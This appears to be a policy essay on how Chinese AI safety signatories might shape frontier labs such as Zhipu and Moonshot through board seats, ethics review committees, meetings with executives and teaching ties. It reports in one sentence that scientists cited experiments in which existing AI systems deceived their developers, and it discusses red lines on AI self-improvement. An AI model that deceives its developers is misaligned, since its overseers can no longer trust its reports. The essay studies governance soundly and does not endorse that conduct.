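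The board changed a week after the GLM-5.2 announcement. According to GMT8 Press' *Knowledge Atlas (02513): Xu Wenming appointed as independent non-executive director* (2026), Xu Wenming joined on 22 June, at the end of the annual general meeting. He became chairman of the remuneration committee and a member of the nomination committee. Tang Ying had held both positions, so Xu almost certainly replaced him. That would fit a resignation announced in May that took effect at the meeting, but the reason for it remains unclear.

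When a director resigns, Hong Kong's rules require the company to publish the reasons given, including any disagreement with the board. A resignation over an unsafe release should therefore leave a public record, unlike an objection from a director who stayed. Nothing connects Tang Ying's apparent departure to safety, and his career was in consulting and advertising.

### What a board seat allows

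The board decides Zhipu's business plans, investment plans and management policies. Under Chinese law a resolution needs a majority of all the directors, five of the nine at Zhipu, so no single director can block one. The three founders on the board need two more votes to pass a resolution, or only one more if the employee director sides with them. The three independent directors can't outvote management unless they win over both investors on the board.

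A lone director has other ways to apply pressure. Zhipu told investors it expected to follow Hong Kong's corporate governance code, which requires companies to comply with each provision or explain why they haven't. The code says directors should be able to take independent professional advice at the company's expense, so a director worried about biological risks could ask for advice from outside biologists. The code also says minutes should record the concerns directors raise.

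Directors have a selfish reason to get their objections into the minutes. If a board resolution breaks the law or the company's articles and causes serious loss, Chinese law makes the directors who took part liable, but it can excuse those whose objections were recorded. A dispute over a plainly unlawful release would therefore probably leave a written record inside the company, though directors have much less reason to document a dispute over a release that is risky but lawful.

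Directors have to act in the interests of the company as a whole, so they can't simply serve the cause of AI safety. When the exchange judges whether a director is independent, one factor that counts against them is being on the board specifically to protect an outside body whose interests differ from the shareholders'. A scientist who joined Zhipu's board as the representative of IDAIS might therefore not qualify as independent. The same scientist could still argue for safety on the grounds that a disaster caused by a GLM model would ruin the company. Chinese company law helps a little, since it requires companies to take account of consumers and the public interest, though it sets no test for how much.

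Zhipu's own description of the board's powers does not mention approving models for release. Zhang Peng is responsible for research and daily operations, so the decision is probably his. The June announcement of GLM-5.2 also suggests this, because the board was "pleased to announce" a model that the company had already launched. The board told shareholders that the launch should increase paid use, and did not mention safety tests. This is weak evidence about the testing, since companies don't normally report test results in stock exchange announcements, but slightly better evidence of what the board thought shareholders wanted to hear.

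The board's power over money is much clearer. In June 2026 shareholders gave it a *general mandate*, a standing permission to issue new shares equal to up to 20% of the existing total. On 9 July the board sold 19.78 million shares, using less than a quarter of that permission, without asking shareholders again. The directors could have attached conditions to the sale, such as reserving a fixed share of the proceeds for safety research. Knowledge Atlas Technology lists three purposes for the proceeds, which are research and computing, expansion and acquisitions, and working capital. Some of the research money may go to safety, but nobody promised that any would.

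### Who is in charge of safety

When Zhipu went public, it did not list AI safety among the duties of any of its board's four committees. The ESG (environmental, social and governance) and strategy committee comes closest to covering it. Li Juanzi chairs the committee, and Liu and Yang Qiang are members. It oversees operations, reviews strategy and large investments, and advises on "material ESG risks".

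The examples Zhipu gave for that phrase were renewable energy, staff air travel, drinking water and waste. They suggest that it had everyday matters in mind, although the phrase is broad enough to include a model that helps someone make a weapon. Zhipu set a target of cutting its electricity use relative to revenue by 5% by 2027, and another of cutting ordinary waste by 2%, but no comparable target for dangerous capabilities. The electricity target has little to do with AI, because it covers the offices, while the company rents computing power from cloud providers.

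The committee could still take up safety if its members wanted to, but they are not obliged to. Its chair is a founder with deep technical knowledge, and two of its three members are AI researchers. The board can give the committee new duties at any time without changing the articles.

Other committees also have useful powers. The audit committee reviews risk management, and its chairman is an independent director, though his expertise is in accounting. The remuneration committee could make managers' bonuses depend on completing tests before a release. At present, incentives depend mostly on the share price. Zhipu's directors and its supervisor received RMB 43.4 million in the first half of 2025, compared with RMB 11.5 million in all of 2024. The company expected their pay for all of 2025 to be only about RMB 9 million excluding share awards, so most of the increase must have come from shares.

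Until its listing, Zhipu also had a supervisor, a separate post that Chinese law created to monitor directors and managers. The last supervisor was a 25-year-old law graduate who had joined the company in 2024, so removing the post probably did little to weaken oversight.

Knowledge Atlas Technology's first annual report after its listing has a chapter on corporate governance but none on AI safety. The report may cover safety elsewhere, and the company may well have an internal safety team that answers to Zhang Peng. But no director has the specific job of hearing that team's objections if he overrules it.

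### The investors' money

Zhipu spends far more than it earns, and outside money has paid for almost everything it has built. In 2024 it lost RMB 2.96 billion on revenue of RMB 312 million, and its research spending alone was seven times its revenue. It lost another RMB 2.36 billion in the first half of 2025.

Zhipu raised more than RMB 8.36 billion in eight rounds before its listing. The listing, at HK$116.20 a share, raised HK$4.9 billion after costs. By 30 June 2026, less than six months later, the company had spent over 93% of that. Taibo reported that Zhipu then sold shares at HK$1,588 each, almost fourteen times the listing price, and raised HK$31.4 billion after costs in a sale completed on 13 July. Zhipu plans to spend all of the July proceeds by the end of 2027.

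Caixin Global (2026) reported in June that Zhipu also planned to list in Shanghai to raise RMB 15 billion, including RMB 12 billion for developing models. The new shares would make up between 2% and 8% of the enlarged company. At 8%, the founders' group would fall to about 26% of the votes.

Having this much money both helps and hurts safety. With HK$31 billion, Zhipu can afford biologists, outside testers and a six-week delay, so it can no longer use a lack of money as an excuse. But investors who paid fourteen times the listing price expect rapid growth, and they can sell as soon as they doubt it. Investors' redemption rights ended when the company went public, so selling is now their main threat. Money doesn't remove every shortage, either. Caixin Global reported that Zhipu and MiniMax raised their prices because demand was strong and computing capacity was limited. When servers are scarce,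 a long safety test takes machines away from paying customers or from training the next model.

### When the founder is also the signatory

Zhang Peng, who signed the Beijing red lines in March 2024 as chief executive of Zhipu, can order a test or postpone a launch the same day he thinks of it. An outside scientist would first have to find out about the release, get a hearing and persuade someone. Zhang runs the management team, so it cannot hide a plan from him. He is also harder to remove than a hired executive, because the founders' votes protect him unless the other large shareholders unite.

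This is as much authority as any signatory has over a frontier company. Even so, safety norms may not have more influence at Zhipu than elsewhere, because Zhang Peng is responsible for the company's growth as well as its safety. Tang also has a large financial stake, with shares worth about HK$43 billion at the July price. If a delayed model lowered the share price by 1%, he would lose over HK$400 million on paper, while an independent professor on a fixed fee would lose almost nothing.

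The Beijing red line on self-improvement poses a subtler problem because it does not specify how much human help is enough. Before the listing, Zhipu gave investors a five-stage path to artificial general intelligence. In the third stage, machines learn by criticising their own work. In the fourth, "without human supervision, machines develop their own attitudes and emotions", and in the fifth they become conscious. Zhipu said it had built models in the first three stages and was advancing towards the other two. Its research plans included "self-evolution paradigms" that would let models keep improving through their own experience.

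None of this clearly breaks the red line. Engineers can approve every step of a system that learns from its own mistakes, and a road map written to attract investors is a poor guide to what happens in the laboratory. The fourth stage also concerns attitudes rather than a model rewriting itself. Still, the person who decides how much human help is enough at Zhipu is a signatory whose company benefits from a lenient standard, whereas an outside scientist could at least disagree with him.

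The founders appear to take the danger seriously. In the same account of its business, Zhipu warned that badly handled AI could have catastrophic consequences and called safety its highest priority. Companies often describe risks to protect themselves from lawsuits, but this passage went further than legal protection required. However, writing it required no sacrifice from the company. Zhipu signed a set of international safety commitments in Seoul in May 2024, about two months after Zhang Peng signed in Beijing. If an outside scientist had signed first, the order would be some evidence that the scientist influenced the company. It shows little here because Zhang was leading the company both times.

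The usual tests of influence work badly on founders for this reason. There is no request from one person to another to trace, and no earlier Zhipu without its founders to compare with the present company. The best remaining comparison is with companies founded by similar people who signed nothing, and Moonshot, with its Tsinghua founders, is the obvious candidate. Even that comparison can't separate the effect of signing from the effect of the beliefs that led someone to sign.

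On 31 March 2025, Zhipu signed an agreement with a bank to prepare for a listing, and nobody from the company signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai that July. This is weak evidence that the founders became quieter about safety as the stakes rose, because people miss meetings for many reasons and Tang signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines the same year.

If a founder held back a finished model for safety reasons while competitors released theirs, that would be much better evidence that safety concerns shape company decisions than his signature on a statement about red lines. He would be giving up his own money, and he would have to justify the delay to shareholders who hadn't signed the statement.

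## Outside directors and advisers

Zhang Peng can postpone a launch at Zhipu because he runs the company. Most of the other signatories are professors or officials, who can take part in a company's decisions only through a part-time post. An *outside director* sits on the board and votes. A member of a company's *ethics committee* reviews research projects and may have the power to refuse them. An *adviser* gives opinions that the company can ignore. For example, Dan Hendrycks, an American safety researcher who signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai, advises Elon Musk's AI company xAI, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter on that year's World AI Conference.

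### Which posts the signatories hold

Among the professors, Zhang Ya-Qin has held the most senior job at a company that now trains frontier models. He was president of Baidu from 2014 to 2019, according to Horizon Robotics' *Annual Report 2025*. He left years before Baidu launched a chatbot and before the first IDAIS meeting, so he could not have applied the IDAIS norms there. His current seats are at other kinds of company. Zhang HongJiang, the founding chairman of BAAI, has even more posts, which the carmaker XPeng lists on its web page *Dr. HongJiang Zhang*.

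| Signatory | Company | Role | Link to frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Baidu | President, 2014–2019 | Develops them, but he has left |
| | Horizon Robotics | Independent non-executive director since March 2024 | None; driving chips and software |
| | AsiaInfo Technologies | Independent non-executive director since December 2018 | None; telecoms software |
| | Chinasoft International | Non-executive director since December 2008 | None; IT services |
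| | WPP | Non-executive director since January 2021 | None; advertising |
| Zhang HongJiang | Ant Group | Independent director since September 2024 | Trains large models and owns part of Zhipu |
| | XPeng | Independent non-executive director | None; electric cars |
| | AAC Technologies | Independent non-executive director since January 2019, chairman since May 2020 | None; phone components |
| | Zepp Health | Independent director since February 2018 | None; smart watches |
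| | Source Code Capital | Venture partner since December 2016 | Early investor in ByteDance |
| | Carlyle | Senior adviser since May 2018 | Private equity investor |

Zhang Ya-Qin is one of twelve directors of Horizon Robotics, according to its 2025 annual report. That year he attended all four board meetings and every meeting of the three committees he belonged to. He sits on the audit committee, which reviews risk management, and the report's Chinese edition, *年度報告 2025*, names him as chairman of the committees on pay and corporate governance. These roles give him several ways to raise a concern about risk. But the full board met only once a quarter, and directors normally get their papers at least three days ahead. A frontier company with the same timetable could release several models between two meetings.

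He probably owes the seat more to his career in industry than to his views on extreme risk. Horizon's founder, Yu Kai, once worked for Microsoft, where Zhang was an executive for 16 years. WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026), a study of who runs and owns Chinese AI companies, counts 16 former Microsoft employees among 52 leading figures in the industry. It also shows how a director can meet people from frontier companies without working for one. Liu Qin, whose firm 5Y Capital backed both Horizon and the model developer StepFun, sits on Horizon's board with Zhang. The chairman of the AsiaInfo group, Tian Suning, signed the Beijing statement alongside Zhang.

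Of these outside posts, Zhang HongJiang's seat on Ant Group's board comes closest to a post at a frontier company. Ant trains its own large language models, the Ling series, though its main business is still payments and finance. GMT8 Press' *Bai Zhongen, He Xiaopeng, and Zeng Shunfu appointed as independent directors* (2026) reports that Ant's new board has nine members, and it names five independent directors, including Zhang. Those five are a majority, so if they agreed, they could order biological tests of Ant's models even if every other director objected, which the three independent directors at Zhipu could not do.

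The seat also connects Zhang indirectly to Zhipu, where one of Ant's investment directors sits on the board. Zhang could suggest that this director ask about safety there, though Ant's management would have to agree. There is no sign that anyone has tried this.

His two investment posts give him less power over companies. A venture partner typically helps a fund find and judge deals but has no automatic say over the companies it has already backed, and a senior adviser has no vote. Either job can give him access to founders.

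Andrew Yao's roles outside Tsinghua are harder to establish. WireScreen's one-line entry lists him only as a professor and dean of the College of AI. It omits his post at the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, so he could also have company roles that it doesn't list. His former students have founded several start-ups, including the self-driving company Pony.ai, but it is unclear whether he advises or owns part of any of them. A role at Pony.ai would tie him to an AI company, but not a frontier one, because Pony.ai doesn't train general-purpose models.

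Xue Lan's most likely company tie would be a seat on the technology ethics panel of Alibaba or Ant. *Alibaba’s CTO On Everything You Wanted To Know About AI Ethics*, an interview on Alibaba's news site Alizila, mentions seven independent experts from technology, law and philosophy but doesn't name them. Neither company appears to publish a full list of members, so Xue's membership is neither confirmed nor ruled out.

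Alibaba's committee does have a staff-level link to Tsinghua. University of Hong Kong's *Fu Hongyu* (2025) describes Fu as the committee's head researcher and a researcher at a Tsinghua centre for industrial development and environmental governance. Fu has written a report titled *AI Security as A Global Public Good*, which is almost the wording of the IDAIS statement from Venice. The similarity is at most a weak hint of a connection, because the biography gives no date for the report and the phrase may already have been in general use among policy scholars.

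None of the confirmed outside seats is on the board of DeepSeek, Moonshot, StepFun, MiniMax, Alibaba, Tencent or ByteDance. Zhipu's board has no outside signatory either.

### Whether Chinese rules explain the small number of seats

Since 2013, the Communist Party's Organization Department has barred serving party and government officials from holding company posts. Retired officials need approval to take such posts, can't be paid for them, and for three years can't hold them at companies in the field or region they used to oversee. Among the signatories, these rules affect Fu Ying, a former vice minister, much more than the scientists.

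A 2011 Ministry of Education notice restricts outside business posts for party members in leadership positions at the universities the ministry runs directly, including Tsinghua. In principle, a university's top leaders may not hold posts in outside businesses. Heads of schools and departments need permission from the university's party committee and can't keep any pay. Ordinary professors have more freedom, but they normally need the university's consent.

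These rules may put some people off, since a dean who can't keep the fee has less reason to accept the work and legal liability of a board seat. But some university leaders still serve on boards. GMT8 Press identifies Bai Chong'en, who joined Ant's board in June 2026, as dean of Tsinghua's School of Economics and Management. AASTOCKS's *螞蟻集團董事名單曝光* names a deputy dean from Peking University among Ant's new outside directors in 2020. Zhang Ya-Qin held his four directorships while dean of a Tsinghua institute.

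A simpler explanation is that frontier companies have had few seats to offer. Hong Kong requires a listed company to have at least three independent directors, making up at least a third of the board, but private companies have no such duty. Of the five start-ups that WireScreen studied, only Zhipu and MiniMax had listed by August 2026. The other three, DeepSeek, Moonshot and StepFun, were still private and needed to appoint outside directors only if their investors insisted.

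The founders also have tight control of their companies. According to WireScreen, Liang Wenfeng holds 81.6% of DeepSeek's main Chinese company, and Yang Zhilin holds 51.8% of Moonshot's. MiniMax's founder had 72.1% of the votes when it listed, through shares with extra voting rights. Such a founder largely decides who joins the board and can usually remove a director who becomes a nuisance. If one of these companies did appoint a signatory, selection would be the first explanation to consider, because the founder must have wanted someone with those views or at least not minded them.

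This shortage of seats may soon ease. WireScreen cites reports that Moonshot and StepFun are preparing to list in Hong Kong and DeepSeek in Shanghai. The two Hong Kong listings alone would create at least six independent seats. If signatories want seats and the companies still choose accountants, investors and friends, the shortage will no longer explain why signatories are passed over. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu already offer some evidence, because they have been listed for many years and have had many chances to appoint a safety scientist.

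### What directors carry from one company to another

A seat on a carmaker's board could still matter to AI safety if directors spread good habits between companies. Researchers call two companies *interlocked* when the same person sits on both boards. Zhang HongJiang sits on the boards of Ant and XPeng. He Xiaopeng, XPeng's chairman and chief executive, has also sat on both since June 2026, so Zhang now helps to supervise him at XPeng and serves alongside him as an outside director at Ant.

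The best-known research on interlocks concerns the *poison pill*, a defence against hostile takeovers. If a bidder buys more than a set share of the company, the pill lets all the other shareholders buy new shares at a discount, which makes the takeover prohibitively expensive. In 1991 the sociologist Gerald Davis found that, among America's largest industrial companies in the 1980s, those that shared directors with earlier adopters of the pill were more likely to adopt one themselves.

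Six years later Davis and Henrich Greve compared the pill with the *golden parachute*, a large payment to executives who lose their jobs after a takeover. Pills spread quickly from board to board, while parachutes spread slowly, mainly among companies based near one another. Shared directors mattered much more for the pill, even though the companies, the decade and the threat were the same. Sharing a director therefore doesn't mean that a company will adopt every practice the director has seen elsewhere.

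In 2009, John Bizjak, Michael Lemmon and Ryan Whitby studied American companies that *backdated* stock options, pretending to have granted them on an earlier day when the share price was lower so that executives started with a hidden profit. A company was more likely to begin backdating if it shared a director with a company known to do it. The increase was about a third of the average probability in their sample. If that average were 9%, for example, the increase would be about 3 percentage points.

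Selection is a problem for all three studies, since companies with similar managers tend to choose similar directors. The backdating result is somewhat more persuasive than the others because companies kept the practice secret, so a board had to learn about it from someone who knew, whereas it could read about poison pills in the newspaper. That person might equally have been a lawyer or a pay consultant as a director.

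For AI safety, the useful lesson is that directors do seem to pass on specific, workable practices. A director who had watched one company hire biologists to test a model could explain to another board what it cost and how long it took. But three differences make the same thing harder here:

- A board can adopt a poison pill by passing a resolution, whereas testing a model is a job for engineers, and management may never bring it to the board.
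- Pills protected managers' jobs, and backdating raised their pay. A long safety test delays their product.
- Directors can only pass on what they have seen. Zhang Ya-Qin is unlikely to come across a test for help with biological weapons at an advertising group or a maker of driving chips.

The last difference would shrink if a signatory joined the boards of two frontier companies, or if Ant developed strong tests for its own models. Until then, a scientist who asks a board for such tests brings in an idea from IDAIS or research. The studies of interlocks provide little evidence of how often that works.

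Studies of professors as directors are more relevant. Bill Francis, Iftekhar Hasan and Qiang Wu examined 1,500 large and medium-sized American companies from 1998 to 2011 and found academics on the boards of about 40% of them. Companies with academic directors performed better and produced more patents. They also paid their chief executives less, which suggests that the professors were willing to monitor management. The link with performance came from professors without administrative jobs, so it may not extend to Yao, Xue and Zhang Ya-Qin, who are all deans. The link is also only a correlation, and successful companies may find it easier to recruit professors.

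In China, Wei Jiang, Hualin Wan and Shan Zhao studied how individual independent directors of listed companies voted between 2004 and 2012. Comparing directors on the same board removed much of the selection problem. Directors with more of their careers ahead of them and more reputation to protect were more likely to dissent, and dissenters were later rewarded with more board seats. Dissent improved governance mainly by alerting shareholders, lenders and regulators.

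That mechanism depends on independent directors' objections becoming public. The companies in the study had to disclose them, but Hong Kong has no general rule requiring this. Horizon records directors' concerns in minutes that are open to other directors but not to the public. A signatory at a Hong Kong company who votes against a release would therefore have to persuade the other directors, or resign and give a reason. The two signatories with the most board seats are also near the end of long careers, so they have less to gain from new appointments, although they have unusually valuable reputations to lose.

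### Ethics committees

An ethics committee might suit a safety scientist better than a board, because it examines research projects and not just accounts and strategy. Alibaba formed one in 2022, headed by its then technology chief, Cheng Li, who told Alizila that the committee aimed to be "a gatekeeper for tech innovation". Outside experts sat on it with staff from Alibaba's research division and its legal and compliance teams. In the interview, Cheng's examples of ethical problems were small merchants losing out in search results, the handling of customers' phone numbers, and deepfakes, and extreme risk did not come up.

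The ethics committee had an obvious weakness, because its chair was also the executive responsible for the Alibaba technology it was supposed to restrain. Alibaba has since set up a separate body for decisions about AI. Caixin's *Alibaba Revamps AI Structure With New Tech Committee* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the chief executive, Eddie Wu, created a group-level technology committee for AI and took charge of it. A professor on the ethics committee could have a vote there and still have no part in discussions about what to build next.

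China now legally requires ethics committees. In the spring of 2026, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other bodies issued trial measures on ethics review for AI, effective 20 March. Zhu (2026), in *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines*, calls them China's first dedicated regulations of this kind. The Chinese Academy of Sciences reprints the full text in its internal bulletin, *清风物语* (2026).

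The measures make companies, universities, hospitals and research institutes responsible for reviewing their own AI work and require them to set up committees. They build on general ethics rules from 2023, which impose the duty on organisations whose research involves ethically sensitive areas. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) notes that the draft required a committee only "where conditions permit", and that the final version dropped this condition. A company without a capable committee can still send its projects to an outside *service centre*, whose business is reviewing such projects.

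Members must include experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. The 2023 rules require at least seven members, some from outside the organisation. This outside-member requirement gives a signatory the clearest legal route into a frontier company, including a private one with no independent directors. But the company chooses the outsiders, and it does not have to choose people who worry about extreme risk.

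The measures also distinguish between members and outside consultants. At least five members, from the different fields, have to attend a full review meeting. They can invite consultants who have no direct interest in the project, but the consultants can't vote. A scientist should therefore find out which role is on offer before accepting.

To get approval, the head of a project submits a plan that covers the data, the algorithms, the testing methods and the expected users, along with an assessment of the risks and an emergency plan. The committee considers six matters:

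- whether the benefits to people justify the risks
- fairness
- whether the system is controllable and reliable
- transparency
- whether people can trace who is responsible
- privacy

The heading on control overlaps most with the signatories' concerns. It covers whether a system withstands extreme conditions, whether users can intervene in its operation, and whether developers have plans for monitoring and emergencies. The measures do not mention weapons, cyberattacks or systems that copy themselves, so a committee could approve a model without discussing any of them, though a member could raise them when weighing risks against benefits.

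The committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or refuse it. A project leader who disagrees can appeal, but only to the same committee. After approval, the committee checks the project at least once a year in most cases, and can suspend or terminate it if the risks have changed. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), which translates the measures, compares this continuing oversight to the regulation of medicines. The comparison is too generous in one respect, because a drug company has to convince a regulator, while an AI company mostly has to convince a committee it has appointed and pays for.

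The measures regulate research and development as a continuing activity and don't require separate approval for a release, so whether a committee can stop one depends on timing. Suppose Moonshot applies in January to develop a new model and the committee approves the plan. In June the engineers find that the model gives useful advice on making a pathogen, and management wants to publish the weights in July. The project leader must report the change in risk. If he does, the committee can suspend the project, which would in effect block the release. If he doesn't, the next scheduled check may not come until the following January, when anyone who wants the weights will already have them.

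Some projects also need a second review by experts whom a ministry or provincial government selects. China Electronics News lists three types:

- systems that merge humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- models and applications that can mobilise public opinion or guide social attitudes
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with safety or health risks

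A popular chatbot could easily fall into the group concerned with public opinion. But the measures waive the second review if existing registration or approval rules, including those for generative AI, already check that a product meets ethical requirements. The best-known products of frontier companies may therefore skip the only stage where the company doesn't appoint the reviewers.

In May the ministry started a pilot programme in the regions that host national AI pilot zones. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) lists algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence among the problems that make reviews necessary. Detailed standards for committees and risk assessments are still to come. Concordia AI reports that CAICT, two of whose officials signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai, plans to help write them and may open a service centre. If those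 officials or their colleagues made the standards cover dangerous capabilities, they could affect reviews at every company, which a professor on a single committee could not do.

The measures also make influence harder to show. A company that sets up an ethics committee after March 2026 is obeying the law, so a signatory's membership doesn't show that he persuaded the company to create it. A committee's refusal or suspension of a project after a signatory objected would be better evidence. Companies must file annual reports on their committees with a government platform, so the authorities may learn of such a case even if the public doesn't.

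### Presenting the statements to executives

The scientists also reached companies without holding any post in them, when they presented their IDAIS statements to Chinese executives in Beijing and Shanghai.

According to the International Dialogues on AI Safety, participants in Beijing discussed existential risk as well as the red lines, and the discussion centred on the need for international cooperation. That emphasis made the meeting easy for the executives, because a chief executive can fully agree that governments should cooperate without changing anything at his own company.

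The best evidence that the Beijing dialogue had some effect is that Zhang Peng of Zhipu and Li Hang of ByteDance signed its statement. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13* observed that neither had previously expressed major concerns about the risks of frontier AI. Perhaps the scientists convinced them, or they may have held these views privately for years or thought it useful to appear on a list with three Turing Award winners.

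At the Shanghai session in July 2025, the scientists asked more of the companies and had a stronger argument, because they could cite experiments in which existing systems had deceived their developers. But the organisers again stressed a "globally coordinated approach" in their summary, which mentions no promise from any company.

Both sessions gave the scientists access that most researchers never get, but no authority over anyone in the room. They could not require an executive to answer, ask for test results or come back three months later to find out what had happened. An independent director can do at least some of that, because Hong Kong's code gives directors a right to information from management.

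Neither account names all the executives who attended, so it is hard to tell whether attending had any effect. With a full list, an outsider could compare companies that sent someone with similar companies that didn't, and see whether the first group published more tests in the following year. Selection would still be a problem, since an executive who gives up an afternoon to hear about deceptive AI may already take it seriously. One example is Zhu Yibo, who signed the statement in Shanghai. As a co-founder of StepFun, he was in a much better position to act on it than any visiting professor.

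## Teachers, students and joint laboratories

Professors also reach companies more slowly, by teaching the people who later run them. The usual example is Moonshot, whose four founders all went to Tsinghua, where Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin work. Their having studied there doesn't establish that they picked up the scientists' worries.

"Studied at Tsinghua" can describe several kinds of tie. Two people may simply have attended the same university, which has more than 50,000 students. One may have taken the other's course. One may have supervised the other's research, which usually means regular conversations about a specific piece of work. Or they may still work together. A signatory could pass on a safety norm through any of these ties, but only someone still in contact can comment on the model a company is building now.

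### Who taught Moonshot's founders

Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's chief executive, entered Tsinghua in 2011. According to Caixin Global's *The Rock Music Aficionado Behind China's Moonshot AI* (2026), he switched to computer science and joined the laboratory of Tang Jie, the signatory who later co-founded Zhipu. Tang called him "the best and most talented student" he had seen in years. Tech Buzz China's *YANG Zhilin (杨植麟)* (2026), a researcher profile, lists Tang as Yang's undergraduate adviser.

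Their joint papers support this. Yang, Tang and William Cohen finished *Multi-Modal Bayesian Embeddings for Learning Social Knowledge Graphs* (2015) in the summer of 2015, just after Yang graduated. It describes a way to work out what a social network's users know about, such as a researcher's main interests. Cohen then co-supervised Yang's doctorate, which Yang completed at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States in 2019.

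Yang and Tang worked together again after Yang came home. *GLM* (Du, Qian and colleagues, 2021) introduced the framework behind Zhipu's models and lists Yang and Tang as its two corresponding authors, who answer for a paper and are usually its senior researchers. Yang, who later founded Moonshot, therefore helped create the technical basis of his main Tsinghua competitor. The GLM method deletes stretches of text and trains a model to fill them in word by word. It beat Google's BERT, then a standard model, by about five points on a set of language comprehension tests.

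Later that year, the pair were corresponding authors again on *P-Tuning v2* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2021), which showed how to adapt a large model to a new task by training only 0.1% to 3% as many parameters as usual. Both papers are about making models more capable or more efficient, not about extreme risk.

Zhang Yutao, Moonshot's chief technology officer, had even closer ties to Tang as a student. Tang supervised his doctorate, according to Tech Buzz China's *ZHANG Yutao (张宇韬)* (2026), and Zhang Yutao was a core developer of AMiner, the search system that Zhang Peng of Zhipu also worked on. The bibliographic database dblp lists papers that Zhang Yutao and Tang wrote together as late as 2020.

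The other two founders have much weaker ties. Zhou Xinyu was a classmate of Yang's and played guitar in his band. Wu Yuxin earned his first degree at Tsinghua and a master's at Carnegie Mellon, then worked at Meta, according to Tech Buzz China's *WU Yuxin (吴育昕)* (2026). No signatory appears among their known teachers. Any of the four may have attended a signatory's lectures, but CVs rarely record that.

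Yang also has a tie to Andrew Yao, though as a colleague rather than a student. He almost certainly held a junior professorship under Yao around 2021, though it is unclear when it ended. A copy of Yang's homepage in the website index NetAtlas describes him as a co-founder of Recurrent AI, his first start-up, and "an assistant professor of Tsinghua University". He left Recurrent AI in early 2023, so he probably wrote this before he founded Moonshot. Yao's institute at Tsinghua has a staff page for an assistant professor who works on large-scale pretraining and few-shot learning, which matches Yang's research. Both of the 2021 papers also list him at Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. A dean has a say in whether a young professor gets promoted, but usually doesn't choose what he works on.

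Writing papers with a signatory is weak evidence of someone's views on risk. Yang also wrote papers with two researchers who disagree about AI risk, according to The Wire China's *Who Is Moonshot AI?* (2025). Yoshua Bengio helped to start IDAIS, while Yann LeCun has publicly dismissed the fear that AI could wipe out humanity.

Tang is the signatory who knows Moonshot's leaders best, but he also has a large stake in Zhipu, a competing company. If he urged Yang to delay a model for safety tests, Yang could reasonably wonder whether he was speaking as a former teacher or as a Zhipu shareholder. Andrew Yao has no known stake in a competing developer, so the same advice would be easier to accept from him.

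### Where Yao Class graduates went

The most powerful Yao Class graduate at a frontier company is probably Yao Shunyu of Tencent, who isn't known to be related to Andrew Yao. He studied in the Yao Class, took a doctorate at Princeton and joined OpenAI in 2024, where he worked on AI agents, according to Yu (2026). (Another AI researcher whose name has the same spelling in English studied physics at Tsinghua and later worked at Anthropic and Google DeepMind.)

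Tencent appointed Yao Shunyu chief AI scientist in December 2025, when he was in his late twenties. Caixin Global's *Tencent Bets Its AI Future on 28-Year-Old From OpenAI* (2026) reports that he answers directly to the president, Martin Lau, and also heads new departments for AI infrastructure and large language models. LabIndex's *Yao Shunyu (姚顺雨)*, a less reliable source, credits him with rebuilding Tencent's training systems from February 2026 and producing a new model in under three months. Someone in that job can probably order a safety test or argue for a delay before the company's leaders discuss a release.

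His documented tie to Andrew Yao is much weaker than this suggests. As a student in the programme, he very likely heard Andrew Yao speak, but there is no sign that they ever did research together. His doctoral supervisor was Karthik Narasimhan at Princeton, who has not signed an IDAIS statement.

Yin Qi, another graduate of Andrew Yao's programme, co-founded the facial recognition company Megvii and became chairman of StepFun in January 2026. Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of StepFun, signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai, but that was six months before Yin became chairman, so Yin can't have prompted it in that role. Yao was closer to Lou Tiancheng, whose doctorate he supervised, but Lou co-founded Pony.ai, which is not a frontier company.

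It is hard to say how many staff at most companies came from Tsinghua, though all four of Moonshot's founders did. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, studied at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou. In 2025 Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 researchers credited on DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China. This shows that China now trains much of its own talent, but a researcher from Zhejiang or Peking University may never have met Yao or Xue.

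Even an exact count of the Tsinghua graduates at each company would measure only the weakest tie. If DeepSeek had 60 and Moonshot had 100, a researcher would still need to find out who taught them and what they were taught.

### Why the dates count against teaching

If Yang learned at Tsinghua that developers should test for dangerous abilities before release, someone there must have held that view by 2015. This is a hoop test: if nobody there held the view by then, the explanation is ruled out, but finding someone who did would not prove that Yang learned it there.

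| Person | Finished studying at Tsinghua | Closest link to a signatory | When that signatory first signed an IDAIS statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang Zhilin | 2015 | Tang Jie, research adviser | September 2024 |
| Zhang Yutao | Before 2023 | Tang Jie, doctoral supervisor | September 2024 |
| Zhou Xinyu | About 2015 | No teacher known | |
| Wu Yuxin | 2015 or earlier | No teacher known | |
| Yao Shunyu | About 2019 | Andrew Yao, founder of the programme | October 2023 |
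| Yin Qi | About 2010 | Andrew Yao, founder of the programme | October 2023 |

Everyone in the table had finished studying at Tsinghua before the signatory closest to them signed a statement, Yang nine years before. Zhang Ya-Qin spoke out slightly earlier than the other signatories. In May 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement from the American Center for AI Safety that called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority. Moonshot already existed by then, and it launched its Kimi chatbot in October 2023, the month of the first IDAIS meeting.

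People often hold a view for years before they sign anything, so the dates don't prove that Tang never mentioned these dangers to his students. BAAI, Tsinghua and other institutions had also published an earlier document, the Beijing AI Principles, in May 2019. It encouraged research on the potential risks of general AI and superintelligence. Yang worked on a BAAI project about two years later, so he could have read it. But it was only about a page of general principles, and it included no request that developers test models for help with weapons.

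A teacher might also pass on a habit of caution instead of a specific rule. Such influence is harder to rule out and just as hard to confirm, because careful people come from every university. Selection also makes a teacher's influence hard to measure, since the Yao Class admits some of the strongest young mathematicians and programmers in China, many of whom would probably have ended up running AI companies whoever taught them.

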